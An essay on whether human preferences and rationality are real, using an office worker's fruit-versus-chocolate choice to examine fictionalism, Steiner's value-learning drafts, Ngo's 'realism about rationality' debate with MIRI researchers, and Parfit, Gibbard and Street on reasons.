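# Are human preferences real? Realism and anti-realism about rationality and values

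## What it means to call preferences a useful fiction

A preference is a comparative evaluation that someone makes from her own point of view. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), this personal element separates preferring tea to coffee from claiming that tea simply is better. Economists use preferences to explain and predict choices, and some moral philosophers hold that satisfying them is the only thing good in itself. Realists about preferences think there is a fact about what a person prefers that does not depend on which model an observer uses to describe her. Anti-realists deny this. Many of them still talk about preferences because it works, and one way to state their view is that preferences are a useful fiction.

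### The fruit and the chocolate

An office worker fills in a form on Monday for the snack she will get at her desk in a week's time. The form offers fruit or chocolate, and she ticks fruit. A week later the trolley comes round at four in the afternoon with both on it. She is free to change her mind, and she takes the chocolate. (Psychologists have studied choices of this kind: Read and van Leeuwen, in *Predicting Hunger* (1998), had people choose between fruit and junk food a week ahead.)

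One of her colleagues thinks she prefers fruit but is weak-willed. Another thinks she prefers chocolate, and that on the first Monday she either misjudged what she would want or ticked the box that made her look sensible. A third thinks she has no single preference. On this view, she evaluated the snacks one way when she filled in the form and another way when the trolley came, and neither evaluation counts more than the other as what she really wants.

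If she regrets the chocolate by five o'clock, each account can explain it. Weakness of will would lead one to expect regret, the colleague who thinks she prefers chocolate can attribute it to guilt about what people are supposed to eat, and the colleague who sees no single preference can count it as one more evaluation, made on a full stomach. A better test is to let her pay a pound, when she fills in the form, for a trolley with no chocolate on it. If she pays with nobody watching, it becomes hard to maintain that she was posing. She might still be misjudging how much she will enjoy the fruit, so the test would have her live through the same fortnight ten times. If she then knows exactly how both afternoons feel and still pays, misjudgement looks like a poor explanation too.

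So evidence can help decide between the colleague who says "fruit" and the one who says "chocolate", but it is much weaker against the colleague who says "neither". He can accept that the office worker ranks fruit first a week ahead and will pay to get it, and that she ranks chocolate first at four o'clock. He can still say that calling the planner her real self goes beyond those observations. Stuart Armstrong, who writes on how machines might learn human values, makes a more extreme claim in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He writes that a superintelligent AI could predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude, without being wrong, that humans are fully rational. The office worker would then have wanted fruit when she ticked fruit, wanted chocolate when she took chocolate, and never made a mistake. But Armstrong's claim is about what behaviour can establish, and a realist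 may hope to find further evidence in the brain.

### The terms, applied to the office worker

A preference ordering ranks options from better to worse according to one person. The notation x ≽ y means that she finds x at least as good as y. The definition usually includes two conditions. Completeness requires that for any two options, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, so she can always compare them, even if she finds them equal. Transitivity requires that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Her ordering seems to be fruit, then chocolate, then nothing on the first Monday, but chocolate, then fruit, then nothing at the trolley.

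Whether these two orderings conflict depends on what counts as an option. Daniel Hausman's chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* repeats the economist Kenneth Arrow's rule that a description of an option must include everything that matters to the agent. If the delay matters to her, "chocolate in a week" and "chocolate now" are different options, and a single consistent ordering can put fruit first among next week's snacks and chocolate first among today's. But someone who distinguishes options finely enough can describe almost any behaviour as consistent, and the description then no longer identifies anyone as weak-willed.

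A utility function assigns a number to each option so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. Her ordering on the first Monday can be represented by 2 for fruit, 1 for chocolate and 0 for nothing, or equally well by 200, 7 and −3. The numbers reproduce the ranking and need not measure pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists once thought of utility as pleasure and derived preferences from it. Vilfredo Pareto reversed this at the start of the twentieth century, deriving utility from preferences and arguing that nobody could measure pleasure accurately.

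Paul Samuelson went further in 1938, proposing to define preferences by choices, with no reference to states of mind. This is the strict sense of revealed preference. In a looser sense, the term covers any preference that an observer infers from choices. In both senses, she revealed a preference for fruit on the form and one for chocolate at the trolley. The strict definition awkwardly excludes preferences about things a person never gets to choose. In Hausman's example, a man called Marty may prefer that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico, but he will never choose whether one does. Economists have mostly not gone as far as Samuelson.

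A realist about preferences thinks the colleagues are arguing about a fact. She preferred the fruit, or she preferred the chocolate, or she changed her mind during the week, and one of these is true even if nobody ever learns which. An anti-realist thinks the answer depends on the model one uses to make sense of her. Fictionalists are anti-realists who also have a view about what such claims are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism* (2007) provisionally defines fictionalists about a subject as those who hold that claims within it are best regarded as a sort of fiction and do not aim at literal truth. On this view, "She really wants the fruit" is part of a story about her, and it is worth saying because the canteen can use it to predict what she will tick on the next form.

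### A model that everyone knows to be false

Physics students learn to calculate how fast a block slides down a frictionless ramp, though no such ramp exists. In this model, a block on a 30-degree slope accelerates at g × sin 30°, or about 4.9 metres per second squared. On an icy ramp with a friction coefficient of 0.05, the true figure is about 4.5, so the calculation is roughly a tenth too high, which is good enough for many purposes. On rough wood with a coefficient of 0.6, the block does not move at all and the model is useless. As the philosopher of science Arthur Fine writes in *Fictionalism* (1998), a theory can be reliable in use without being true, and without the things it mentions existing.

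The comparison with preferences is difficult because the ramp model contains both an acceleration, which is real and which the model gets approximately right, and a frictionless surface, which doesn't exist and is assumed only to simplify the calculation. Realists think a preference is like the acceleration. On their view, the office worker does prefer fruit, and everyday talk gets this roughly right even though it leaves out hunger, habit and the smell of chocolate. Fictionalists think a preference is like the frictionless surface. Since a successful model can contain both kinds of thing, the success of preference talk can't settle which kind a preference is.

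### Steiner's search for "the values"

Philosophers have long discussed useful fictions, and according to Fine, the fullest expression of the idea is Hans Vaihinger's once popular philosophy of "as if". In February 2019, Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values), applied the phrase to human preferences. This went against the dominant practice in his field, which, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), assumes that preferences adequately represent human values. If that assumption is right, someone building an AI system needs to find a person's preferences and pass them on to the machine.

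Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, describes several drafts in which he tried to work out how to do value learning. In his first design, people show a program examples of good outcomes, and the program looks for what the examples have in common. But too many other concepts fit the examples about as well as the intended one. The concept that fits best is "things that humans would give as examples", which differs from what the humans meant wherever they make mistakes. So he turned to modelling the humans themselves, through their associations, their rules of thumb for judging things and their verbal reasoning about the future. He hoped to convert preferences from a human format into a machine format, and he assumed that he could locate those preferences using some best model of human desires.

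The models Steiner came up with were, in his words, "too fine-grained to have a basic object that was 'the values.'" Such a model of the office worker would contain an association between four o'clock and sugar, a rule of thumb about fruit on working days, and the sentence "I'm trying to cut down". Together these might predict both the tick and the chocolate, but none of them is her preference between the snacks. Steiner compares values to the word "heap". People have no explicit definition of a heap, and nobody minds that what they count as one shifts with context. What people judge to be good also shifts with context, yet they still believe it has an essence that someone could distil.

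In a comment under the post, he wrote that he used to think anyone looking for a stand-in for human preferences should look at effects on the real world. He now took much more seriously the idea that preferences "live" in "a model that is itself a useful fiction".

Failing to find preferences in a detailed physical description of a person is weak evidence that they don't exist. A list of the positions and speeds of all the molecules in a jar of gas has no entry for temperature either, and few people conclude that temperature is a fiction. Preferences could likewise be real features of a person that only appear at a coarser level of description. But the motions of the molecules determine a single temperature, whereas Steiner denies that the details of a person determine a single set of preferences. In a later essay, *Goodhart: Endgame*, he argues that several first-person stories can fit the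 same data and all be acceptable models of the same physical system. He thinks that even complete knowledge of his brain would leave room for different inferences about what he wants, so the intuition that there is one set of "True Values" is not a sound basis for further reasoning.

The argument depends mostly on that claim about uniqueness, which needs more support than the failure of 2019 provides. In *The artificial intentional stance*, a follow-up on Daniel Dennett's idea that people predict one another by attributing beliefs and desires, Steiner offers one argument for it: the psychological models people use have changed over history, so there must be at least that much leeway. A realist can reply that models of chemical composition have changed too, although water was H₂O throughout.

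### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about whether preferences are real tend to slide between four questions:

- Does rational thought have a simple theory? (Richard Ngo calls the mindset that expects one "rationality realism".)
- Are there facts about what it is rational to believe, want or do?
- Does a person have a definite preference ordering?
- Can anyone find out what it is?

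Steiner's own comment shows how easily this happens. He describes his change of view about preferences as becoming more of a "rationality anti-realist", a label from the debate about simple theories.

Suppose mathematicians produced a one-page theory of how an ideal reasoner forms beliefs and picks actions. The office worker could understand all of it and still ask why she ought to reason that way, so a simple theory does not guarantee that there are facts about what she ought to do. There could also be such facts without a simple theory. Perhaps she ought to eat the fruit, but this depends on so many details of her health, her week and her promises that no short theory could yield it. Definite preferences do not require a simple theory of thought either. Someone whose thinking is completely disorganized might still choose chocolate over fruit every time.

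What the office worker prefers is also a separate question from what it is rational for her to do. Ben Garfinkel's *Realism and Rationality* describes realism, very roughly, as the view that there are some things we should do or think. Error theorists hold that all claims of that sort are false. An error theorist can accept that the office worker ranks fruit over chocolate over nothing, and deny only that she should therefore do anything. A realist in this sense can say that she ought to eat the fruit because it is good for her, even if she has no settled preference. Her preferences settle what she should do only if we add a claim that Garfinkel calls subjectivist, which is that a person should do whatever best fulfils her own preferences. If we accept that claim, then where her preferences are unsettled, what she should do is unsettled too.

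Whether an ordering exists and whether anyone can discover it are the hardest questions to keep separate, because most arguments for anti-realism start from the difficulty of discovery. If the office worker leaves the company before the trolley arrives, she may have a definite preference that nobody will ever learn. So the fact that observers can't infer an ordering from her behaviour doesn't show that she lacks one. The two questions are still related, because nobody can discover an ordering that doesn't exist.

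There are also many possibilities between a complete ordering of preferences and none at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences. Sometimes she could fill the gap in only one way but hasn't reflected enough to do so. Sometimes she could fill it in several ways, and which one she will arrive at is undetermined beforehand. And sometimes she can't fill it, as when someone can't say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. A realist can accept all three. It may be a fact about the office worker, independent of anybody's model, that she has no overall ranking of fruit and chocolate. Her colleague who says "neither" becomes an anti-realist only if he adds that one good model gives her a ranking, another good model gives her a different one, and nothing about her makes either the right one.

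### Five positions on what a preference is

| Position | Claim | The office worker |
|---|---|---|
| Mental-state realism | A preference is a state of mind that can cause choices. | Some state in her favoured one snack, or the state changed during the week. |
| Behaviourism | A preference is a pattern in choices, with nothing further behind it. | She picks fruit on forms and chocolate from trolleys. |
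| Interpretationism | A person has the preferences that the best interpretation of her behaviour attributes to her. | She prefers whatever makes most sense of her overall, and two interpretations may tie. |
| Fictionalism | Sentences about preferences are not literally true but are worth using. | "She wants fruit" is a handy line for the canteen. |
| Eliminativism | There are no preferences, and people would do better to stop talking about them. | Only the processes behind the tick and the grab need explaining. |

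Mental-state realism is closest to common sense. An encyclopedia article also titled *Preferences* equates preferring one state of affairs to another with desiring it more strongly, and reports that some philosophers think a preference can cause action. Behaviourism is also a modest form of realism by the definition used here, since what she ticked and what she took are facts regardless of how anyone models her, though it sounds like a denial that preferences are real. Francesco Guala, a philosopher at the University of Milan, argues that neither view fits how economists work. He takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on a person's beliefs and can have quite different underlying causes, much as many different materials are fragile. This would explain why economists are so reluctant to say what preferences are, since the underlying cause doesn't matter for their purposes.

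Interpretationists can be realists or anti-realists about preferences. If one interpretation of a person is always better than its rivals, her preferences are as definite as a realist could want, but they are less definite if good interpretations tie. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the blogger jbkjr (2021) takes the anti-realist side on a broader question, holding that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system "is" an agent.

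Fictionalists and eliminativists may agree completely about what exists but disagree about what to do with the language. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on fictionalism does not treat the bare claim that the things in question do not exist as distinctively fictionalist. Hermeneutic fictionalists say that ordinary speakers never aimed at literal truth, so the colleagues were telling stories about the office worker all along. Revolutionary fictionalists allow that the colleagues meant every word literally, but recommend that they stop doing so. Steiner's remark that preferences "live" in a useful fiction is compatible with either view.

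## Whether there is a simple theory of rational thought

In September 2018, Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, published the essay *Realism about rationality*, named after a mindset he disagreed with. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, were working on agent foundations, the attempt to describe mathematically what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason. Ngo was sceptical of this work, and he thought this was because he had a different view of what intelligence is like.

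### Momentum and fitness

A 1,000-kilogram car moving at 20 metres per second has a momentum of 20,000 kilogram metres per second. If it hits an identical parked car and the two lock together, they move off at 10 metres per second, because total momentum stays the same. Predicting this takes only the cars' mass, the first car's speed and that one rule, whatever the make of car. An organism's fitness, roughly its success at reproducing, is just as useful to biologists, but they can't calculate a beetle's fitness by putting its traits into a simple equation. Ngo thinks the full function would need a description of the beetle's whole body, its genes and its surroundings.

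Realists about rationality, in Ngo's sense, expect intelligence to be more like momentum. Ngo expected it to be more like fitness, mainly because the examples we have are messy: animal brains, human concepts and artificial neural networks. He conceded that humans can use their intelligence to handle many things it did not evolve for, which seems to suggest a general principle. But an animal can also thrive in a habitat its ancestors never saw, and this doesn't make fitness easier to formalise.

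Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) had already raised a similar question in *How intelligible is intelligence*. They asked how far efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, as in physics, and how far they have to be a collection of special-case solutions. They thought the answer would help constrain forecasts of AI development.

The word "efficient" matters here because a simple theory of intelligence exists if efficiency doesn't count. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Its definition fits on a page, but no physical computer could run it. Ngo excludes AIXI for the same reason that he doesn't count physics as a simple and powerful description of biology.

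One of Ngo's readers argued that efficient methods tend to be complicated, and gave the example of multiplying two square grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for grids with n rows. More complicated methods take about n^2.8, and still more complicated ones about n^2.4. With a thousand rows, and ignoring constant factors, the three take a billion steps, about 250 million and about 16 million. Another reader replied that the schoolbook method is good enough if the number of steps only has to grow as some fixed power of n. So whether multiplication has a simple theory depends on how fast the method must be, and the same may be true of thought.

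### The nine marks of the mindset

Ngo lists nine ideas that seem natural to a rationality realist, three of which are about intelligence and action. A realist expects a simple, powerful framework for intelligence, which assumes that intelligent systems share something important despite their differences. She expects an ideal decision theory, a single correct rule for turning beliefs and goals into choices. This assumes that the best rule is the same in every environment, but a commenter objected that the world can always contain someone who punishes agents for using a particular rule. She also expects advanced AI to be an agent, which assumes that high intelligence and the pursuit of goals tend to occur together.

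Another three are about belief. The realist takes Turing machines (idealised computers) and Kolmogorov complexity to be foundational for the theory of knowledge. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity. The realist assumes that this measures the simplicity that makes a hypothesis credible. But the measure depends on the programming language, and Daniel Filan, who accepts a form of rationality realism, admitted that the same dependence in AIXI troubled him.

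The realist also thinks that a given body of evidence fixes how confident one should be, say 70 per cent that it will rain, even for someone with little time to compute. This assumes that limited thinkers don't have several equally reasonable answers. She also thinks that Aumann's agreement theorem matters for humans. The theorem states that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their present probabilities are common knowledge, then those present probabilities must be the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, once invoked it against a man who suggested they agree to disagree. One of Ngo's readers pointed out that each person would need to know exactly what information the other might have, and that one error along the way would spoil the result.

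The remaining ideas are about values. One is that morality is like mathematics, in that some moral reasoning is simply correct. Another is that it makes sense to ask what people would want after an idealised process of reflection, and that the answer doesn't depend much on arbitrary matters such as the order in which they hear the arguments. The last is that contradictory preferences or beliefs are a serious fault apart from any harm they do, even in someone skilled at avoiding money pumps, which are series of trades that others could use to exploit her.

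Ngo did not claim that all nine are false, and he granted that the cluster is a bit messy. One can hold some without the others. For example, the idea that morality is like mathematics belongs largely with the sense of realism in *Realism and Rationality*, which is about whether there are facts about what to do. A reader could accept that idea and still expect intelligence to be messy.

### Is 51 prime?

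Ngo's conversation with a friend about moral intuitions directly prompted the essay. Ngo said that evolution had given people a jumble of these intuitions, that they might contradict each other when extrapolated, and that he could live with some contradictions. His friend replied that this was like having an intuition that 51 is prime and adopting it as an axiom. Ngo thought morality was more like taste in food. A person may want her tastes to be consistent, but she may ignore that wish if the tastes are strong enough.

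The friend answered that his preferences about how to reason were much stronger than his particular moral preferences. He also said that if someone scaled Ngo up to run on a vastly larger brain, the contradiction would break Ngo's thinking. Ngo doubted this, because a much smarter agent might still be "weirdly modular", as humans are, and there might be no canonical way to scale him up.

The comparison with 51 is weaker than it looks. Since 51 is 3 × 17, adding "51 is prime" to ordinary arithmetic produces a contradiction, from which classical logic lets one derive anything, including 1 = 2. Clashing preferences don't spread in this way. The office worker who ranks fruit first on the form and chocolate first at the trolley isn't thereby committed to any preference about other foods. The friend therefore needed to argue separately that a contradiction in preferences would do general damage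 to a larger mind, but in Ngo's account of the conversation he only asserted this.

Ngo also asks what happens when people extend the everyday model of a person with consistent beliefs and goals to unfamiliar cases, such as a far more intelligent agent with the same goals. This might be like using Newton's physics to approximate relativity. Newton's formula for momentum is only half a per cent too low at a tenth of the speed of light, but at nine tenths the true momentum is 2.3 times what the formula gives. Or it might be like cavemen using their intuitions about thrown rocks to reason about outer space. The model's success in everyday situations doesn't tell us which comparison is right, because Newton's physics and the cavemen's intuitions both work well in familiar conditions.

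### What biologists can and can't formalise

Several readers objected that Ngo had picked a bad example, since biologists have a good deal of mathematics about fitness. In population genetics, fitness is the expected number of descendants, often relative to that of rivals. Suppose a tenth of the beetles in a wood carry a variant, that their offspring inherit it, and that they leave 1.1 offspring for every one that the others leave. In the next generation their share is

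0.1 × 1.1 / (0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.109.

After 24 generations they are a majority. Filan mentioned the Price equation, which is more general. It splits the change in a trait's average value in a population into a part due to the association between the trait and fitness, and a part due to differences between parents and offspring.

These equations take the figure of 1.1 as given and don't explain why carriers of the variant do better. The reason might be a thicker shell that helps only while a certain bird is common and the winters are mild. Ngo's claim was about this missing step from traits to fitness. Physics has similar gaps, since Newton's second law gives a body's acceleration only after someone supplies the force on it. But physicists often have a short formula for the force too, as with gravity, while nobody has a short formula for calculating 1.1 from facts about shells, birds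 and winters. So the contrast with physics still holds for the causes of fitness, though there is a neat theory of its consequences.

This is still a serious concession to the realists, because a neat theory that takes untidy inputs may be all they want. Filan expects a theory of bounded rationality (rationality with limited computing power) to be about as neat as electromagnetism. He adds that engineers who use electromagnetism also need materials science to work out how particular substances respond to electric fields. The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty likewise needs inputs from elsewhere. To apply it, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. The rule doesn't derive the office worker's utilities from her neurons, so someone has to find them another way, if they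 exist.

### Does foundational research depend on it?

Abram Demski, who was working on agent foundations at MIRI, later reviewed the essay and said he hadn't liked it. He said it attacked a straw man. He thought rationality was more like fitness than momentum, and that becoming a thorough anti-realist would barely change how important he considered MIRI's research. Evolutionary biologists use fitness without worrying about exactly how real it is. He compared the sceptics to people telling biologists that they didn't need a theory of evolution.

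Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the comparison supported the opposite conclusion. He argued that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work will learn more by giving them to animals and observing the effects than by studying what makes animals evolutionarily fit. *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, sets out Shah's reasoning in three premises. The first is that it is very hard to use imprecise theories to build things two or more levels of abstraction above them. The second is that real advanced AI systems are at least two levels above mathematical theories of rationality, and the third is that those theories will always be imprecise. Filan answered that a computer keeps working when some of its transistors fail because its higher layers tolerate some failures, so a theory with known margins of error might also support several layers.

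The wiki notes that Ngo doubted there was a neat theory to discover, whereas Shah doubted that one would help. Demski's reply is effective against the inference that if there is no momentum-like theory of rationality, there is no useful one. But it barely addresses whether a simple theory exists, and on that question he is closer to Ngo than his tone suggests.

### The astronomers who began with circles

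A commenter called Villiam defended the realists with a story about two groups of early astronomers. The first group assumes that planets follow a simple mathematical rule, picks the circle as the simplest shape, and starts measuring the circles. The second says that nature is too complicated for such a rule. The circles turn out to be wrong, but descendants of the first group eventually work out the orbits, because the second group had nothing to work on. Ngo answered that planets happen to be easy to formalise and impossible to experiment on. If the subject were what makes people happy or what makes start-ups succeed, the second group could make progress by trying things out, while the first might spend years on elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications.

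The argument resumed with *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), which describes the field as using almost entirely mathematical methods to study something in the real world. Altair compares it to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out without experiments. An anonymous critic replied under the essay that people remember the mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger amount that didn't. If so, computation might be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a clean theory. Another commenter, aysja, replied that most experiments lead nowhere either, and listed ideas that began as pure thought, including Galileo's account of relative motion and Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity.

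Neither list gives a success rate, so they mostly show that both outcomes happen. The state of the work is more telling. After more than three years on the problem, Altair wrote that he did not yet have a theory that made strong enough claims to check, and that he wouldn't be surprised if it took several more years. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds that intelligence is intelligible in principle but similarly admits that today's AI looks more like alchemy than chemistry. That position is reasonable, but it is a forecast about a science that doesn't exist yet.

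### What happens in the limit

Ngo accepted part of Demski's criticism and restated his view, distinguishing how something functions from what it is. People learned how voltage, current and resistance are related before anyone knew that the current in a wire is a flow of electrons, and the later discovery explained cases that had been puzzling. Cognitive scientists might similarly find regularities in how intelligence works without knowing what it is.

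Ngo then reserved "realism about rationality" for the claim that ever greater intelligence approaches a well-defined limit, perfect rationality. Fitness may not have such a limit. One beetle can be fitter than another, but perfect fitness would presumably mean living for ever and having infinitely many offspring, and Ngo doubts that such extremes even make sense. He came to think the core disagreement was about how much we can infer about the AI systems people are actually worried about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence.

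This version is better than the original because it no longer depends on whether biologists have equations. Demski partly agreed but denied that his field was mainly about the limit. He described researchers as inheriting an ideal from probability and decision theory and trying to make it more realistic. One example is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats rationality as a way of improving with limited resources. Ngo replied that if the ideal is incoherent, starting from it won't lead to much progress. Probability theory is the obvious counterexample, since it grew out of idealised games of chance and statisticians use it every day without being ideal reasoners.

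### Ngo's change of mind

In a comment under Altair's essay, Ngo wrote that his position had changed dramatically over the previous few years and that he now endorsed something very close to what he had called rationality realism, though he would have to reread his essay to say exactly how close. He also thought that people should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics. In 2018 he had given sociology as an example of a subject where that approach goes wrong.

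Ngo gives no argument for the change in the comment, and when a reader asked for a write-up, he offered only what he called the closest thing he had. Some of his thinking appears in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, where he praises a research organisation for taking seriously the idea that there are deep, principled theories of intelligence still to be discovered. He also writes that the principles of agency are "scale-free", meaning that evidence about economies and societies can improve our understanding of artificial agents, and vice versa.

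Ngo may have changed his mind less than his announcement suggests. In the same comment he endorsed another reader's view of a broad field of study running from Pascal on probability to Darwin, Turing and Chomsky, and that reader had warned against expecting one final theory of agents. Ngo has also been developing an account of agents as coalitions of smaller agents with their own interests. He thinks that coalitions and AIXI-like ideal agents converge in the limit of optimality, but that the coalition is the better model of any realistic agent before then, including some well beyond human level. So he still doubts how much we can learn from the limit, but he now expects deep principles to govern the untidy cases as well.

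### What this means for preferences

Even if realists are right and someone finds a simple theory of ideal agents, it might fit no human being. Suppose the office worker is a coalition of a planner who wants fruit and a snacker who wants chocolate. An ideal agent could combine the two by giving each side's interests a fixed weight and maximising the total. If each afternoon's snack matters equally to both sides, regardless of what they had on other days, this agent would choose fruit all week when the planner's weight is above one half and chocolate all week when it is below. A real office worker might settle on fruit for three days and chocolate for two. A simple theory of bargaining could explain that arrangement without establishing which snack she prefers.

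If intelligence is like fitness, as Ngo argued in 2018, a person's preferences could still be definite, since even a disorganised thinker can have definite preferences. Similarly, a beetle in a particular wood may have a definite expected number of offspring even though nobody can calculate it from the beetle's traits.

Demski's review says, however, that if pressed we have to admit that an organism's fitness function doesn't exist, because each individual in effect has its own environment, nearer to some food sources than its neighbours are. An expected number of offspring is an average, and someone has to choose the circumstances to average over. If we hold every detail of the beetle's life fixed, the average is just the number of offspring it actually has. Averaging over the whole wood gives one figure, and averaging over the whole county gives another. The office worker's preference between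 snacks may also depend on whether we ask about forms, about four o'clock, or about a typical fortnight. Each of these questions can have a definite answer, but a realist about preferences has to explain why one of them is what she really prefers.

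## Whether there are facts about what it is rational to want

We could choose between the office worker's two rankings of fruit and chocolate by picking the one that is rational for her to have. The colleague who calls her weak-willed does something like this, since he implies that the ranking on the form was the sensible one. But this only helps if there are facts about what it is rational to want. Someone who calls her preference for chocolate irrational may be reporting such a fact, or he may be expressing his own disapproval. He may also be trying to report a fact and failing, because no such facts exist.

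### Coherence and reasons

According to John Broome's *Reasons and rationality*, the noun "rationality" appeared in 1627 as a name for the faculty of reason. It now also refers to a coherent state of mind, roughly one that could have come from exercising that faculty. Suppose the office worker believes at four o'clock that she ought to take the fruit, all things considered, but deliberately takes the chocolate. She is incoherent because her belief and her intention clash. She can fix this by putting the chocolate back or, equally well, by deciding that chocolate is fine after all.

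Responding to reasons is different from having coherent attitudes. A woman who is allergic to nuts has a strong reason not to eat chocolate that contains them, but if she doesn't know about the nuts, she can eat it without any conflict among her attitudes. A man who smokes forty cigarettes a day, knows what they do to his lungs and doesn't care may be just as coherent. Philosophers disagree about whether he is ignoring a reason to stop.

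The philosopher Niko Kolodny asks why anyone should be coherent. Suppose a cult member believes he ought to hand over his savings. If people always had a reason to do what they believe they ought to do, his belief would give him a reason to hand over the money, however foolish the belief was. Perhaps he only has a reason to make his belief and actions match, either by paying or by dropping the belief. But if he pays, it is hard to see what he has gained from the match.

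Kolodny concludes that rationality, in the sense of coherence, has no authority of its own. His Transparency Account tries to explain why it seems to have some by appealing to a person's own beliefs about reasons. The cult member already thinks he has conclusive reason to pay, so when someone calls him irrational for keeping his money, it seems to him that he ought to pay. *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality* argues that this explanation fails and sketches an alternative on which rationality has a genuine normative role.

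Whoever is right, coherence doesn't determine which snack the office worker should want. Someone who always ranks fruit first may be just as coherent as someone who always ranks chocolate first. If one of them is mistaken, the mistake must be about reasons.

### Four accounts of "irrational"

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people can make such mistakes. He held that facts give us reasons. For example, the fact that calling an ambulance might save someone's life is a reason to call one. He thought that nobody can explain the concept of a reason in other terms. If we try to explain it by saying that a fact "counts in favour of" something, Parfit (2001) points out that this phrase just means "is a reason for".

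Parfit's opponents are subjectivists, who think that what a person has most reason to do depends only on her desires, or on the desires she would have if she knew more. Kirchin (2017), in *Reading Parfit*, sets out the argument against them. If subjectivists use "she has most reason to do it" to mean just "it would best fulfil her desires", their theory amounts only to the claim that whatever best fulfils her desires best fulfils her desires. If they mean something more, they have to accept that a person who wants to be in agony, for no further reason, has most reason to seek it. Parfit found this incredible. According to The New York Review of Books, he even denied that satisfying a desire is ever in itself a reason to act.

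Yonatan Shemmer's *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* gives a more ordinary example of the problem. The narrator jumps from rock to rock without a rope. He knows that a fall could disable him and that he would then curse his younger self for the rest of his life, but he is in no pain now and doesn't care what happens to him later. On Parfit's view, the future pain gives him a reason to be careful now. A theory that counts only his present desires has trouble accounting for that reason.

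Allan Gibbard, an American philosopher and expressivist, thinks that calling an act rational expresses acceptance of norms that permit it, and calling it irrational expresses acceptance of norms that forbid it. On this view, the colleague who calls the chocolate irrational isn't describing a property of her choice. Carlsmith, who writes on ethics and AI, takes a related view, describing ethical thought as an especially general form of deciding what to do.

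Simple versions of this idea have trouble with logic. If "you should take the fruit" means something like "hurrah for taking the fruit", it is unclear what "it's not true that you should take either the fruit or the chocolate" could mean. Gibbard's solution uses pairs (w, n), where w is a complete description of the facts and n is a complete set of norms. "She should take the fruit" is true at every pair where n, applied to the facts in w, requires her to take the fruit. "Not" picks out all the other pairs, and "or" combines two sets of pairs. Someone who accepts "she should take the fruit or she should take nothing" and then rejects "she should take nothing" is left with pairs in which she should take the fruit, as logic requires.

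Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, thinks there are truths about reasons but that they depend on the person. This view is a kind of constructivism. The office worker has reason to do whatever follows from her own values and the facts. If she cares about her health above all else and misjudges what chocolate does to it, she can be wrong about her reasons. But Street thinks no truth about reasons holds independently of everybody's evaluative attitudes, so she is not a normative realist.

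*Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, outlines her main argument against realism. The argument starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. If selection shaped our values without regard to any independent truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to have ended up near those truths. A realist could reply that evolution favoured ancestors who detected the truths, but a simpler explanation of why people care about their children is that caring parents left more descendants. Ben Garfinkel, in *Realism and Rationality*, says he knows of no realist who has really answered this argument. He adds that it leaves open the possibility of normative facts that nobody can detect, though most people would find that absurd.

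Error theorists think that claims about what people ought to want are attempts to state facts, and that they are false. Jonas Olson thinks the problem is the idea of reasons that apply to a person regardless of her desires or any rules she has adopted. He doesn't object to the claim that a chess player has a reason to move her bishop diagonally, because this is only a claim about what the rules of chess require. Bart Streumer goes further and applies the error theory to all normative judgements, including judgements about what to believe.

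### The man who doesn't care about Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described a hedonist who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences, and cares equally about all parts of his future except Tuesdays. On Tuesdays he minds pain as much as anyone, but he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a much milder one next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about the operations, and he doesn't think Tuesdays are special in some other way.

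The choices he makes in advance follow a consistent rule. He multiplies each day's pain by a weight, 0 for Tuesday and 1 for Wednesday, and picks the lower total. If the Tuesday operation involves 90 units of pain and the Wednesday one involves 10, they count as 0 and 10, so he chooses Tuesday. These choices are complete and transitive, so if he is irrational on the Sunday when he books the operation, the requirements of a preference ordering don't explain why.

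*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* mentions that Nick Bostrom used the case in a paper on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If there are facts about what it is rational to want, a sufficiently intelligent version of the hedonist might notice his mistake. If there are no such facts, he could keep booking operations for Tuesdays however intelligent he became.

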